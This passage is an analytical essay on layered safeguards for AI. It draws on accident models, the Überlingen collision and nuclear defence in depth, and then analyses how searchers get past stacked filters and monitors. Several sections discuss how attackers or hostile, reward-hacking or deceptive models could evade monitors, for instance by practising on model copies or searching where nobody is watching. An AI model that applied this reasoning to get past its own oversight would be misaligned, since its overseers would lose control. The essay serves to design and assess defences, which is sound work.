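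Developers' incentives depend on who suffers when a model is misused. Grossklags and colleagues analyse a "weakest-target game", in which the attacker hits only the least protected computers. Because nobody wants to be last, people spend more on protection than is best for the group for nearly all parameter values. Someone seeking to misuse AI also chooses the least protected model, but the victims of a biological attack are mostly not the developer's shareholders. A developer therefore has much less reason to avoid being last than a computer's owner does. A public ranking restores some of that incentive by embarrassing the company with the weakest protection.

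Varian's argument for a due-care standard also applies here. Fining the most careful developer would achieve nothing, and compensating the others would make them even less careful. A better approach is to set a minimum that every developer must meet and hold those who fall short liable. Alongside its ranking, FAR.AI published a candidate, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, built entirely from defences that some developers already use. It is less demanding than Varian's standard, which is set at the socially optimal level. A minimum based on current practice shows what is feasible, but the best level of care could be much higher.

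A leading developer's effort can compensate for others' weak safeguards when it protects people no matter which model an attacker uses. For example, if a careful developer uses its model to find and repair flaws in widely used software, an attacker with a badly guarded model has fewer flaws to exploit. This work adds up across developers, so it follows the total-effort rule, and the developer with the most to gain may end up doing nearly all of it.

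Research into better safeguards is closer to best shot, because once one developer has found and published a method that works, the others don't need to rediscover it. They still need to use it, however, and the weakest-link rule applies to that step. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with a publicly described defence, yet breaking two of the four models still cost less than $300.

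## Checking that a safeguard is a separate layer

Many safeguards that look like separate layers on a diagram tend to fail along with the ones they are supposed to back up, because they share staff, equipment or management. Accident researchers have studied this problem for decades. The British psychologist James Reason came up with the best-known illustration of it, the Swiss cheese model, which AI developers have borrowed.

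### Reason's slices

*Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors, argues that the important question after an accident is how and why the defences failed, not who blundered. Some defences are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others rely on people, such as surgeons and pilots, or on procedures. Reason compares each defence to a slice of cheese whose holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident normally happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

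Holes open because of active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips, mistakes and broken rules by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects usually don't last long. At Chernobyl, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, managers and the people who write procedures. They can lie dormant for years, and the decisions behind them need not have been mistakes. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many you swat, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

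A single management decision can weaken several layers at once. It can cause errors through time pressure or fatigue, and leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. Suppose a hospital is short of staff one night in ten. On those nights the pharmacist checks prescriptions in a hurry, the nurse skips the second check, and nobody looks into alarms. Say each layer misses 1% of dangerous errors on a normal night and 20% on a short-staffed one. Averaged over all nights, each layer misses 2.9%, and someone who multiplied the three averages would expect 0.0024% of errors to get through. The true figure is 0.08%, about 33 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the short-staffed nights. Engineers call a condition like short staffing a common cause, because it makes several layers fail together.

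### A collision over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo plane near Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two planes died. Readers can follow the accident through four layers in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

The first layer was the air traffic controller in Zurich, whose job was to keep the aircraft apart. The controller was working alone, which was normal at night. Because of an unexpected late arrival at a nearby airport, the controller had to move back and forth between two radar monitors ten feet apart, and didn't notice in time that two aircraft at 36,000 feet were on crossing courses.

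The second layer was a computer alert for such conflicts. Maintenance work had disabled its visual display that night. An acoustic alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but three seconds later the controller repeated an instruction that was making things worse.

The third layer was the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe, where a controller saw the conflict on radar and tried three times to phone Zurich. Zurich's main phone system was down for planned maintenance, and the backup was programmed incorrectly. The Karlsruhe controller could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required coordinating with the responsible controller first, which also depended on the phone.

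The last layer was TCAS, an onboard system that detects other aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The Zurich controller noticed the danger only 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the two TCAS units, which coordinate their advice, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS said to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The controller then told them the other aircraft was at two o'clock, to their right, when it was coming from their left. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the impact, while the controller was busy with the late arrival again.

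*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), separates immediate from systemic causes, which correspond roughly to active failures and latent conditions. The immediate causes are the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow it against TCAS. One systemic cause is that management had for years tolerated one controller working at night while the other rested. The BFU also found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first, while the Boeing operator's manual put TCAS first. Both crews did what their training had taught them, and the last layer had been flawed since the Tupolev's manual was written.

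Reason's picture fits most of this well, but it fits the last layer, TCAS, less well. The staffing practice left one overloaded person with no colleague to catch a mistake, and maintenance on the same night disabled both the visual alert and the phones. TCAS, however, gave the right advice, and the crew disregarded it because another safeguard, the controller, had started working again a few seconds earlier and told them to descend. If the controller had noticed nothing, the Tupolev's crew would have received only the order to climb, and the aircraft would probably have missed each other.

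### Five levels in a nuclear plant

The slices in the Swiss cheese model came from nuclear engineering. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the first version to a sketch on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety bureau, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese a few years later.

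Wreathall was drawing on defence in depth as nuclear engineers practise it. The standard description is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Four physical barriers keep the radioactive material in: the fuel itself, its cladding, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment. Five levels of defence protect those barriers and, if they fail, the public.

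| Level | Situation it starts from | What it must do | Typical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal operation | Prevent faults | Cautious design, good construction, trained staff |
| 2 | Something has drifted from normal | Detect it and bring the plant back | Automatic limits on power and pressure, inspections |
| 3 | An accident the designers planned for, such as a broken coolant pipe | Prevent core damage and keep radioactive material inside | Emergency safety systems |
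| 4 | An accident worse than the design allowed for | Limit the damage and protect the containment | Improvised cooling from any source of fresh water |
| 5 | A large release | Protect people nearby | Sheltering, evacuation, food controls |

Each level takes over in a worse situation than the one before. The IAEA group gives prevention priority because a plant becomes less predictable the further it gets from normal operation. The group also forbids operators from continuing to run a plant with one element missing on the grounds that the others remain, and forbids designers from using accident management at level 4 to excuse faults at levels 1 to 3.

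The group calls the independence of the levels a key element, and much of its advice is about how that independence can be lost. A fire, flood or earthquake can both cause an accident and disable the equipment meant to deal with it. Engineers therefore put duplicate systems in separate places, so that one fire can't reach both, and use different designs for the same job, so that one design error can't disable both. For a few events, such as the sudden rupture of the reactor's pressure vessel, independent levels aren't feasible. The group then asks for several precautions in the choice of materials, inspection and safety margins, which in effect treats the vessel as a link in a chain and makes that link very strong.

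Every level has three prerequisites: cautious assumptions, quality assurance and a safety culture (a shared commitment to safety among everyone involved). A poor safety culture weakens all five of a plant's levels, like the short-staffed nights at the hospital.

Independent levels also make safety easier to verify. According to the IAEA group, when a plant has several, each need only be moderately reliable, so engineers can observe its failure rate in practice. A few hundred trials will usually reveal failures in a part that fails once in a hundred uses, but they provide almost no data on one that must fail only once in a million. The scheme is still in use. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), an addendum, applies it to small modular reactors, and its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) updates the method for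 checking that a plant's defences are comprehensive at all five levels.

### What chemical engineers agree to count

Chemical plants have long lists of safeguards, and engineers there use a method called layer of protection analysis to decide which ones deserve credit in a risk calculation. A safeguard that passes is an independent protection layer. It has to meet three conditions:

- It is effective. When it works as designed, it prevents the harm by itself, which means detecting the problem, deciding what to do and acting, all in time and with enough capacity.
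- It is independent. It shares no sensor, controller, valve or operator with the failure that started the trouble, or with another layer that already has credit.
- It is auditable. Someone can check by tests and records that it works, and how often it fails. Engineers generally want it to fail no more than one time in ten.

Training, written procedures and routine maintenance are very important, but they normally don't count as separate layers. They work by making other layers more reliable, so crediting them separately would count the same protection twice.

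Suppose a reactor's temperature control fails once in ten years, causing an explosion unless a safeguard works. The plant lists four safeguards: an operator who responds to a high-temperature alarm (fails one time in ten), an automatic shutdown with its own sensor and valve (one in a hundred), a relief valve (one in a hundred) and an annual training course. Multiplying the control's failure rate by those of the first three safeguards gives one explosion in a million years. But the alarm reads the same sensor as the control, so it may stay silent for the same reason the control failed. The relief valve is too small for a runaway reaction. Only the shutdown counts as a separate, effective layer, so the estimate becomes one explosion in a thousand years.

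The independence test also explains Überlingen better than the Swiss cheese model does. The TCAS equipment was technically separate from the controller, but both depended on the same pilots to move the Tupolev. An engineer applying the test would have asked what those pilots would do if TCAS and the controller gave conflicting instructions.

### Objections to the cheese

The most practical complaint about Reason's model is that it doesn't show where the holes are. Larouzee and Le Coze cite several researchers who object that it gives investigators no method for identifying the slices and holes in a real workplace, and doesn't show how individual, local and organizational causes are linked. The model also contains no probabilities and no rule for combining them.

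Even regular users of the Swiss cheese model disagree about what it means. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, gave a questionnaire to 85 healthcare quality professionals who said they knew the model well. They answered 15.3 of 23 items correctly on average, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing. Only 31% recognized that an active error is one of the holes. When asked how to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice, although both answers fit the model. Perneger alone decided which answers were right, and the respondents were volunteers who were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. Still, the model does little to explain defence in depth if it leads people to patch existing defences and forget about adding new ones.

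Reason conceded much of this. In a 2006 paper that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, he wrote that no experiment could refute the model and that he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. He was already worried in 1997 that investigators were going too far in tracing accidents to causes remote in time and place. By 2008 he held that there is no single right view of accidents and that practical usefulness matters more. That is a fair defence of a teaching aid, but it also means that nobody can cite the model as evidence that a particular stack of safeguards is safe.

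A second group of critics objects to the arrow through the holes, which suggests that accidents proceed in a straight line. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls Reason's model "complex linear". Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, regards it as a new version of Heinrich's domino theory from the 1930s, in which each falling domino knocks over the next. She adds that Reason's model assumes the barriers are independent. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also classes both Reason's and Heinrich's models as chain-of-event models. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a modified version of Reason's model, reports the related criticism that the original is static.

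Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics have attacked one simplified drawing, which Reason made for readers outside the high-risk industries. A 1993 version has a separate path through which management decisions damage the defences without any error by front-line staff, and a 1995 version has arrows running in both directions. They consider the model systemic because it covers the whole organization, including its senior managers. They also suggest that some critics had reputations to build or rival methods to sell, but note that Reason and Wreathall ran a consultancy themselves. Neither side's motives affect whether the criticism is correct.

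Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, an essay written in Reason's honour, gives a better answer to the domino charge. One falling domino is sufficient to bring down the next, whereas in Reason's model the failure of one barrier is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, because the next barrier will normally hold. This is right about the model, but Hopkins grants in a footnote that real barriers are often not fully independent, and that sometimes the collapse of one does cause the rest to collapse. He adds that this "is not the fault of the model". He may be right, but it is a serious problem for anyone who uses the model to argue that failure is unlikely.

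*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, centres on this problem. Perrow argues that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine complex interaction and tight coupling. In complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see. In tight coupling, one event follows another too quickly to allow recovery. Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. This and other readings misled the operators into cutting back the emergency cooling that would have protected the core, so the failure of one safeguard led people to disable another. Perrow also argues that adding safety devices can make such unexpected interactions more likely, and Scott Sagan later extended this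 argument to the drawbacks of redundancy.

According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason turned Perrow's thesis into the problem of holes lining up. This leaves out the interactions Perrow described, since the slices in Reason's picture never touch each other. Reason accepted that complex systems can contain more latent conditions, but held that a simple system with poor defences is more vulnerable than a complex one with good defences. He also points to aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and air traffic control centres that had gone several years with almost no catastrophic failures. Several years is a short record for rare disasters, and the Überlingen controller worked in an air traffic control centre.

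A more convincing reply to Perrow is that engineers can loosen the coupling. The IAEA group notes that most severe reactor accidents leave substantial time between the first fault and the point where core damage is inevitable, and level 4 depends on that time. The pilots over Lake Constance had 36 seconds between the first TCAS order and the collision, too little time to resolve contradictory instructions. Perrow's argument gives reason to ask how each layer affects the others and how much time there is to find out, but it doesn't show that layers are useless.

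### Four questions about an AI safeguard

The same tests work for AI. If a safeguard fails either of the first two tests below, its failure rate shouldn't be multiplied with those of the other layers.

1. **Could it stop the harm alone?** A log of an AI agent's actions stops nothing unless someone reads it and can intervene. If the agent can send out stolen data in two seconds and the reviewer answers alarms in ten minutes, the reviewer isn't a layer against that theft, though they may be one against slower harms.

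2. **Does it rely on another layer's output?** Suppose a filter flags 90% of dangerous requests, and a human reviewer correctly blocks 90% of the dangerous requests they see. If both check every request and fail independently, 1% get through. If the reviewer sees only what the filter flags and decides whether to block it, 19% get through, which is worse than letting the filter block requests by itself. Other dependences are harder to spot. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning relies on the training that is supposed to keep that reasoning honest.

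3. **Would anyone notice if it failed?** A monitor that has crashed and a monitor with nothing to report are equally silent. One remedy is to send it harmless imitations of dangerous actions at regular intervals and check that the alarm reaches the person who has to respond.

4. **Has anyone tested it with the others switched off?** If a filter stops 990 of 1,000 test attacks, the monitor behind it faces only ten. Even if it catches all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Testers should run all 1,000 attacks against the monitor alone, in an isolated copy of the system. They should then look separately at the ten that beat the filter, because those are the kind the monitor will have to catch in use.

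## Checking whether something searches for the gap

Even fully separate safeguards leave some dangerous cases that none of them catch, and how much this matters depends on whether those cases arise by accident or someone searches for them. If a tired doctor writes the wrong dose, the pharmacist, the nurse and the alarm would all miss it only by chance. But someone who wants weapon designs from an AI model will look for a request that every filter misses, and can keep trying after the first refusal.

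### How far a search gets

Let h be the joint miss rate of a stack, which is 0.001 for three independent layers that each miss 10% of dangerous cases. A random fault gets only one try, but a searcher who makes n independent tries gets through at least once with probability

1 − (1 − h)^n

This comes to 9.5% for 100 tries, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000. A fourth layer would cut the figure for 1,000 tries to 9.5%, but with 10,000 tries it would be back at 63%. Each new layer therefore means a searcher needs ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. That may be enough against a burglar, who risks arrest with every try, but a short program can send 10,000 prompts to a chatbot overnight.

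Passwords rely on this kind of protection, which works because there are far more possible passwords than an attacker can try. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 dialogue by Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends writing down the assumptions behind a system's security as plain facts that someone could doubt. For example, one might assume that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as 50 coin tosses, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. The attacker's chance of success is then at most about 1 in 1,100. The trillion-guess limit in turn assumes that the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, and that the attacker keeps going for less than a month and opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together, these assumptions allow about 780 billion guesses, which is within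 the limit.

The formula underestimates the chance of success for a searcher who learns from failure. If exactly one case in 1,000 is open, a searcher who crosses off each failed case is sure to find it within 1,000 tries and needs about 500 on average. A searcher who understands the system may need very few. In MIRI's dialogue, a program accepts a kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10^2400 inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Only one input in 10^2300 is bad, so a billion random inputs a second wouldn't hit one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who has studied the program might still find one.

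Applying a failure rate from one kind of attempt to another is risky. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that layered filters stopped every conventional attack on one dataset but failed against 71% of attacks designed for layered defences.

### Holes that overlap anywhere

Suppose now that the searcher is perfect and will find any open case. Then the size of h no longer matters, only whether it is zero, that is, whether any case gets past every layer.

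Making layers independent doesn't stop a perfect searcher. If three layers fail independently and each fails sometimes, then sometimes all three fail together, and a perfect searcher will find such a case. The same is true of the ten independent techniques in Dung and Mai's example, whose joint failure rate of one in ten billion applies only if nothing is searching for a gap. Layers stop a perfect searcher only if every case is covered by at least one of them.

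Suppose one filter blocks every dangerous request in English but none in other languages, and a second filter does the reverse. If half of all dangerous requests are in English, each filter alone misses 50% of them, but together they miss none.

| Stack | Random fault gets through | 1,000 independent tries succeed | Perfect searcher succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers, each missing 10% | 0.1% | 63% | Always |
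| Ten independent layers, each missing 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | Always |
| Two filters, each missing 50%, with no overlap | Never | Never | Never |

In practice, someone would soon write a request half in English and half in French, and the designers would have to make sure at least one filter covered it.

Random testing can't show that h is zero. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that h is below about 0.3%, but an enormous number of cases could still be open. Ruling them all out takes an argument that covers cases nobody has listed, which a whitelist can provide. MIRI's dialogue proposes that an advanced AI should use only methods an operator has approved, rather than any method the operator hasn't forbidden. This excludes methods nobody thought of, which a list of forbidden methods would let through. However, an approved method may still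 turn out to be dangerous, and the software that enforces the list may have bugs.

### Getting caught

Most real searchers can't keep trying forever, because a failed try can give them away. Suppose each try gets through with probability h, and each failed try ends the search with probability q, for instance because the company closes the attacker's account. Let P be the chance that the search eventually succeeds. Either the first try works, or it fails without ending the search and the searcher is back at the start:

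P = h + (1 − h)(1 − q)P

Solving for P gives

P = h / (h + (1 − h)q)

With h = 0.001 and q = 0.1, P is about 1%, because the searcher makes about ten tries on average before the search ends, and ten tries with a 0.1% chance each add up to about 1%. If q were zero, P would be 100%.

| Independent layers, each missing 10% | No failed try ends the search | 1 in 1,000 does | 1 in 100 does | 1 in 10 does |
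|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
| Two | 100% | 91% | 50% | 9.2% |
| Three | 100% | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Four | 100% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Extra layers only delay a patient searcher unless there is also detection, which makes them valuable again by limiting how many tries the searcher has to find the gap. Once h is well below q, P is close to h/q, so adding a layer with a 10% hole cuts the risk about tenfold, as does making detection ten times as likely. An attacker may also stop because success isn't worth the effort of further tries, as in Varian's attacker-defender model.

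All this assumes that the defender can see the searcher's attempts. *AI safety mindset*, an article written largely by Yudkowsky for the website Arbital, gives a counterexample. A limit on password guesses works as long as attackers have to send every guess to the machine. If they can get the scrambled form of the password that the machine stores, they can test guesses against it on thousands of their own processors without the machine's owner noticing. Similarly, an attacker who has a copy of an AI model, or of a similar one, can practise on it. If the practised attack has a 50% chance of working on the real system, h is 0.5 instead of 0.001, and with q = 0.1 the attacker eventually succeeds 91% of the time. An AI agent that plans carefully before it acts also does most of its searching out of sight, unless someone can reliably read its reasoning.

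A searcher may also be able to choose tries that nobody will notice. In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Ben Pace imagines a prison where the inmates do odd jobs. If the staff start watching office block 17, they can reward good work and punish plotting there, but anyone who was planning a tunnel will now dig it in block 18. The staff are watching more of the prison than before, yet q for the tunnel is still zero. Pace argues that tools for understanding what goes on inside an AI model can likewise make the model more useful without making it more secure, if they leave part of its reasoning that nobody can follow.

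Detection can also come too late. Pace notes that by the time the owners of a government computer notice an intruder, the intruder is already inside and acting against them. Detecting failed attempts helps only if a failed attempt usually comes before a successful one, and if somebody responds before the next attempt.

Finally, stopping one searcher may not stop the search. If a hundred attackers each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is back to 63%. Closing an account achieves little if its owner can open another in a minute. Likewise, shutting down one misbehaving AI agent achieves little if the company still runs the same model in thousands of other places. In that case, q matters only if a failed attempt leads the company to withdraw or repair the model itself.

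### Yudkowsky's first line of defence

Yudkowsky concludes that developers should avoid having to win such a contest. The argument on Arbital begins by comparing a bridge with a cipher. Bridge engineers need to find one design that stays up, while cryptographers need one that withstands every attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A secure cipher is harder to build, and it is also harder to know that it is secure, since a long run of failed attacks doesn't prove that the next one will fail.

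Adding machinery therefore doesn't always make a system safer. The German Enigma machine scrambled each letter by passing it through three rotating wheels. In 1926 its designers added a reflector, which sent the letter back through the wheels. This meant that no letter could come out as itself, although the second pass seemed to double the scrambling. Codebreakers who suspected that a message contained a certain phrase could slide the phrase along the coded text and rule out every position where a letter matched. For a 20-letter phrase, this eliminates about 54% of the wrong positions.

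Arbital presents this as a warning about safety schemes with many parts. The warning applies to parts that change what other parts do, as Enigma's reflector did. Adding a filter that can only block requests is different, because it can catch requests the other filters miss but can't let through any they would have stopped. It may still make people careless or introduce bugs of its own.

The seven-key example in MIRI's dialogue is more directly about layers. A programmer worries that someone might read the file of users' passwords, so they encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. They could encrypt that key too, and continue until there are seven hidden keys. But anyone who has found the file and the first key has probably discovered a way to read the whole disk, so the other six add very little. The extra code for hiding keys may even contain the bug that lets the attacker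 in. A better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The computer can still check a password by scrambling what the user types and comparing the results, but reading the file no longer gives an attacker the passwords, so the programmer doesn't have to assume that attackers can't read the disk.

Strengthening one defence does not close the routes around it. Arbital describes a program that performs a dangerous action only after receiving the right password. Its builder has mathematically proved that the program never accepts a wrong password, and has locked the machine in a fortress with explosives in the walls. But the program compares passwords one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake, so a guess that starts with the right letter takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who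 measures these delays can find the password letter by letter. There are about 2 × 10^28 possible passwords of 20 lower-case letters, but the attacker needs at most 520 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out the noise in the timing. Arbital compares the fortress to a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert, which attackers can walk around even if its height is doubled.

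Small flaws can also combine. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) describes a program with a dozen weaknesses, none serious in ordinary use. An intelligent attacker might find all twelve and chain them together, but someone who tests for one flaw at a time would rate the program as fairly safe.

For this reason, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* rejects the idea that developers can add security at the end. Every part exposed to an attacker, and every part that interacts with those parts, has to be robust. It also explains why Yudkowsky has little patience with modest improvements to a bad design. Improvements multiply the odds of success, so a fivefold improvement would raise a project's chance of success from 15% to 47%, but would only reduce odds of a million to one against it to 200,000 to one. People who disagree about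 whether a safeguard is worth adding may therefore agree about how much it improves the odds, but disagree about how hopeless the rest of the system is.

Arbital doubts that humans could ever build a system that keeps a superintelligence from getting what it wants, or know that they had succeeded. It proposes that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone or get around its other safety measures. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states this as a design rule. If an AI has an off switch, the designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to protect the switch. To keep the AI off the internet, they should build one that wouldn't use a connection even if it had one, and still not connect it.

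In this view, an AI that looks for a way out of its box and finds none is already a failure, because its designers are running a computation that would hurt them if it succeeded. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives two ways to avoid this. Either the AI's aims are good enough that nobody minds what it finds in a given area, or it doesn't search that area at all. Ensuring that a harmful search finds nothing is only a fallback.

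These arguments are compatible with having layers. Yudkowsky, in *Niceness is the first line of defense*, describes measures such as boxing an AI as backstops. The Non-adversarial principle compares them to the containment shell of a nuclear plant, which engineers build even though they intend the core never to melt. The MIRI dialogue also recommends hiding the password file even after hashing the passwords. It rejects relying on a series of mediocre fences with no solid wall among them. Its example is an amateur who applies twenty homemade codes one after another, believing they can't all be breakable. An intern at an intelligence agency cracks the result in an afternoon.

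Nobody knows how to implement the principle yet, and Arbital calls this a major open problem because useful searches tend to contain harmful ones. An AI that looks for any way to fetch the coffee will, if it is clever enough, notice that it can't fetch coffee after someone has switched it off. If the designers make it want the off switch to work whenever people want to use it, the AI gains a reason to influence what people want. Until someone solves this, safety has to depend on the backstops more than Yudkowsky would like.

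### Optimizers without malice

An optimizer can find a gap without wanting to harm anyone. According to MIRI's dialogue, the "adversary" part matters less than "the optimization part", meaning a process that strongly selects for particular outcomes.

Suppose a training process tries different versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. One version in 100,000 exploits a mistake in the scoring, and any version that does so outscores every version that doesn't. A version picked at random would almost never exploit the mistake. But a process that compares 1,000 random versions has a 1% chance of keeping one that does, and a process that compares 100,000 has a 63% chance. These figures come from the same formula for repeated tries, with versions of a model in place of attacks. More searching makes the process more likely to keep a version that exploits the mistake, even if the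 process has no information about the mistake, because it selects whatever scores best.

Evolution works in a similar way. The biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects for low numbers of adults. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* recounts that some populations became less fertile, as anyone hoping for restraint might have expected, but others took longer to mature, and others ate more of their own eggs and larvae. All of these changes kept the number of adults down, which was the only thing Wade selected for.

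Machine learning usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a model in many small steps, each meant to improve its score. If the score comes from a second model, the judge, SGD will tend to push the first model towards whatever the judge overrates. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* therefore counts "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" as a possible adversary of such a judge.

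A training process is a much more limited searcher than a criminal, because it only exploits flaws that affect the score. If developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, training will favour cheating that the monitor misses. If they keep the monitor's verdicts out of training, SGD puts no direct pressure on the model to evade it. For each layer, a reader can ask whether its output feeds back into the optimization. That feedback may run through people, since developers who keep changing the training recipe until the monitor stops flagging cheating are also selecting for models that the monitor can't catch.

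### Does training have an adversary?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted part of Yudkowsky's argument but objected, in comments on the Arbital page, that it conflates two problems. In the first, developers optimize a system for a flawed target X and are unhappy when they get X. In the second, they optimize for X but get an agent that pursues a different goal, Y. Christiano finds it reasonable to assume, as a precaution, that an optimizer might optimize very well. He considers it much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of SGD might produce a malicious superintelligence, and the Arbital text contains no defence of that assumption.

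Yudkowsky replied that both problems call for the same way of thinking. With a flawed target, designers have to foresee every strange way to score well, which pits their search against the AI's. An agent with a different goal might pretend to pursue X, so fixing all the known differences between X and Y doesn't show that none remain. On whether such agents will appear, Yudkowsky pointed to humans, who ended up with other goals even though evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success.

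Christiano's distinction still matters when counting layers. SGD optimising a flawed score puts pressure only on the layers that affect that score, while a hostile agent would try to get past every layer it knew about, including those the developers had kept out of training. An argument that shows only that SGD is optimising a flawed score doesn't justify treating every layer as if a clever opponent were studying it.

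Christiano also argued that some safety proposals fail because they would make AI systems a hundred times as expensive, or because they work only if AI develops in an unlikely way. Time spent on subtle weaknesses leaves less for these problems, so researchers have to trade one risk of failure against the other. Christiano preferred to find workable approaches first and apply the security mindset to them afterwards, and guessed that this would also have been the right order in the early days of cryptography. This order makes sense if there is time for the second step, but Yudkowsky expects AI to become dangerous too quickly for that.

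Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, goes further and holds that training has no adversary at all. A computer defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. SGD doesn't adapt to defeat a training technique, so one that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution. Pope agrees that users will attack a finished model, and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But that AI doesn't exist yet during the training that might produce it, so it can't sabotage that training.

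*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* replies that false assumptions are enough to create an adversary. Developers always assume something about training, for example that it can't teach a model to deceive them. They are safe if the assumption is true, but if it is false, a more capable learner is more likely to discover what they hoped it wouldn't, so they would be better off with a weaker one. The essay counts any situation like this as adversarial. In its example, a company trains an AI to write programs, rewarding good performance and penalizing security flaws. One day the AI writes a program with a flaw that the reviewers can't detect, and they give it full marks, which rewards the AI for flaws they can't see.

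This definition of an adversary is very broad. A driver with faulty brakes would also be better off with a weaker engine, but nobody would call the car an adversary. Unlike a car, a learning system may discover the fault and exploit it. But a commenter on the essay pointed out that a system such as a reactor can do harm without understanding anything when assumptions about it are false, and that an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it. The essay gives good reason to distrust untested assumptions about training, but it doesn't show that a system will try hard to exploit every false one.

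Much of the remaining disagreement is about how often training goes wrong by itself. Suppose a company trains a model, checks it with a monitor that catches 90% of hostile models and never raises a false alarm, and starts again from scratch whenever the alarm sounds. If 90% of training runs produce a well-meaning model, the one that finally passes is hostile only 1.1% of the time. If just 1% of runs do, the one that passes is hostile 91% of the time. This happens even though nothing in the example is working against the monitor, because the monitor has many more chances to miss a hostile model when hostile models are common. Pope thinks training can instil good values fairly easily, while Yudkowsky thinks nearly every attempt will fail.

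Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, takes a middle position in a comment on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, asking for very low failure rates without assuming an adversary from the start. Shah argues that developers who hope to detect a hostile AI before it becomes powerful need a very reliable detector, even though nothing powerful is trying to fool it yet. A random failure at this stage can create an adversary, which makes the failure hard to correct.

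Multiplying the probabilities of the two stages gives the risk per model. Suppose training produces a hostile model 1% of the time, and that model's search for a way past the remaining layers succeeds 1% of the time, as it does with three layers and q = 0.1. The risk is then one in ten thousand per model. Over a hundred models, there is a 63% chance that at least one is hostile and a 1% chance that at least one gets through. If hostile models can search without any risk of being stopped, the layers only delay them, and the chance that at least one gets through rises to 63%. So Pope's 99% technique would be a remarkable achievement for a single model, but an industry that trains hundreds of them would still need layers, and would need to catch failed attempts.

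Multiplying the two stages also assumes that a hostile model is no better at getting past the layers than the figures allow. That would be wrong if the model had helped write the monitoring software. It could also be wrong if AI capabilities suddenly jumped, because developers would have tested their layers only against much weaker searchers. Shah's relative optimism depends on AI improving gradually, and Shah says evidence for a sudden jump would radically change it.

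## Measuring whether layers fail together

Many of the calculations above assume that layers fail independently. Giving each layer its own staff and equipment makes this more plausible, but measuring how close a real stack comes to independence requires counting the cases that every layer misses.

### The size of the overlap

Suppose one layer misses a share p1 of dangerous cases and another misses p2. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both miss:

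joint miss rate = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

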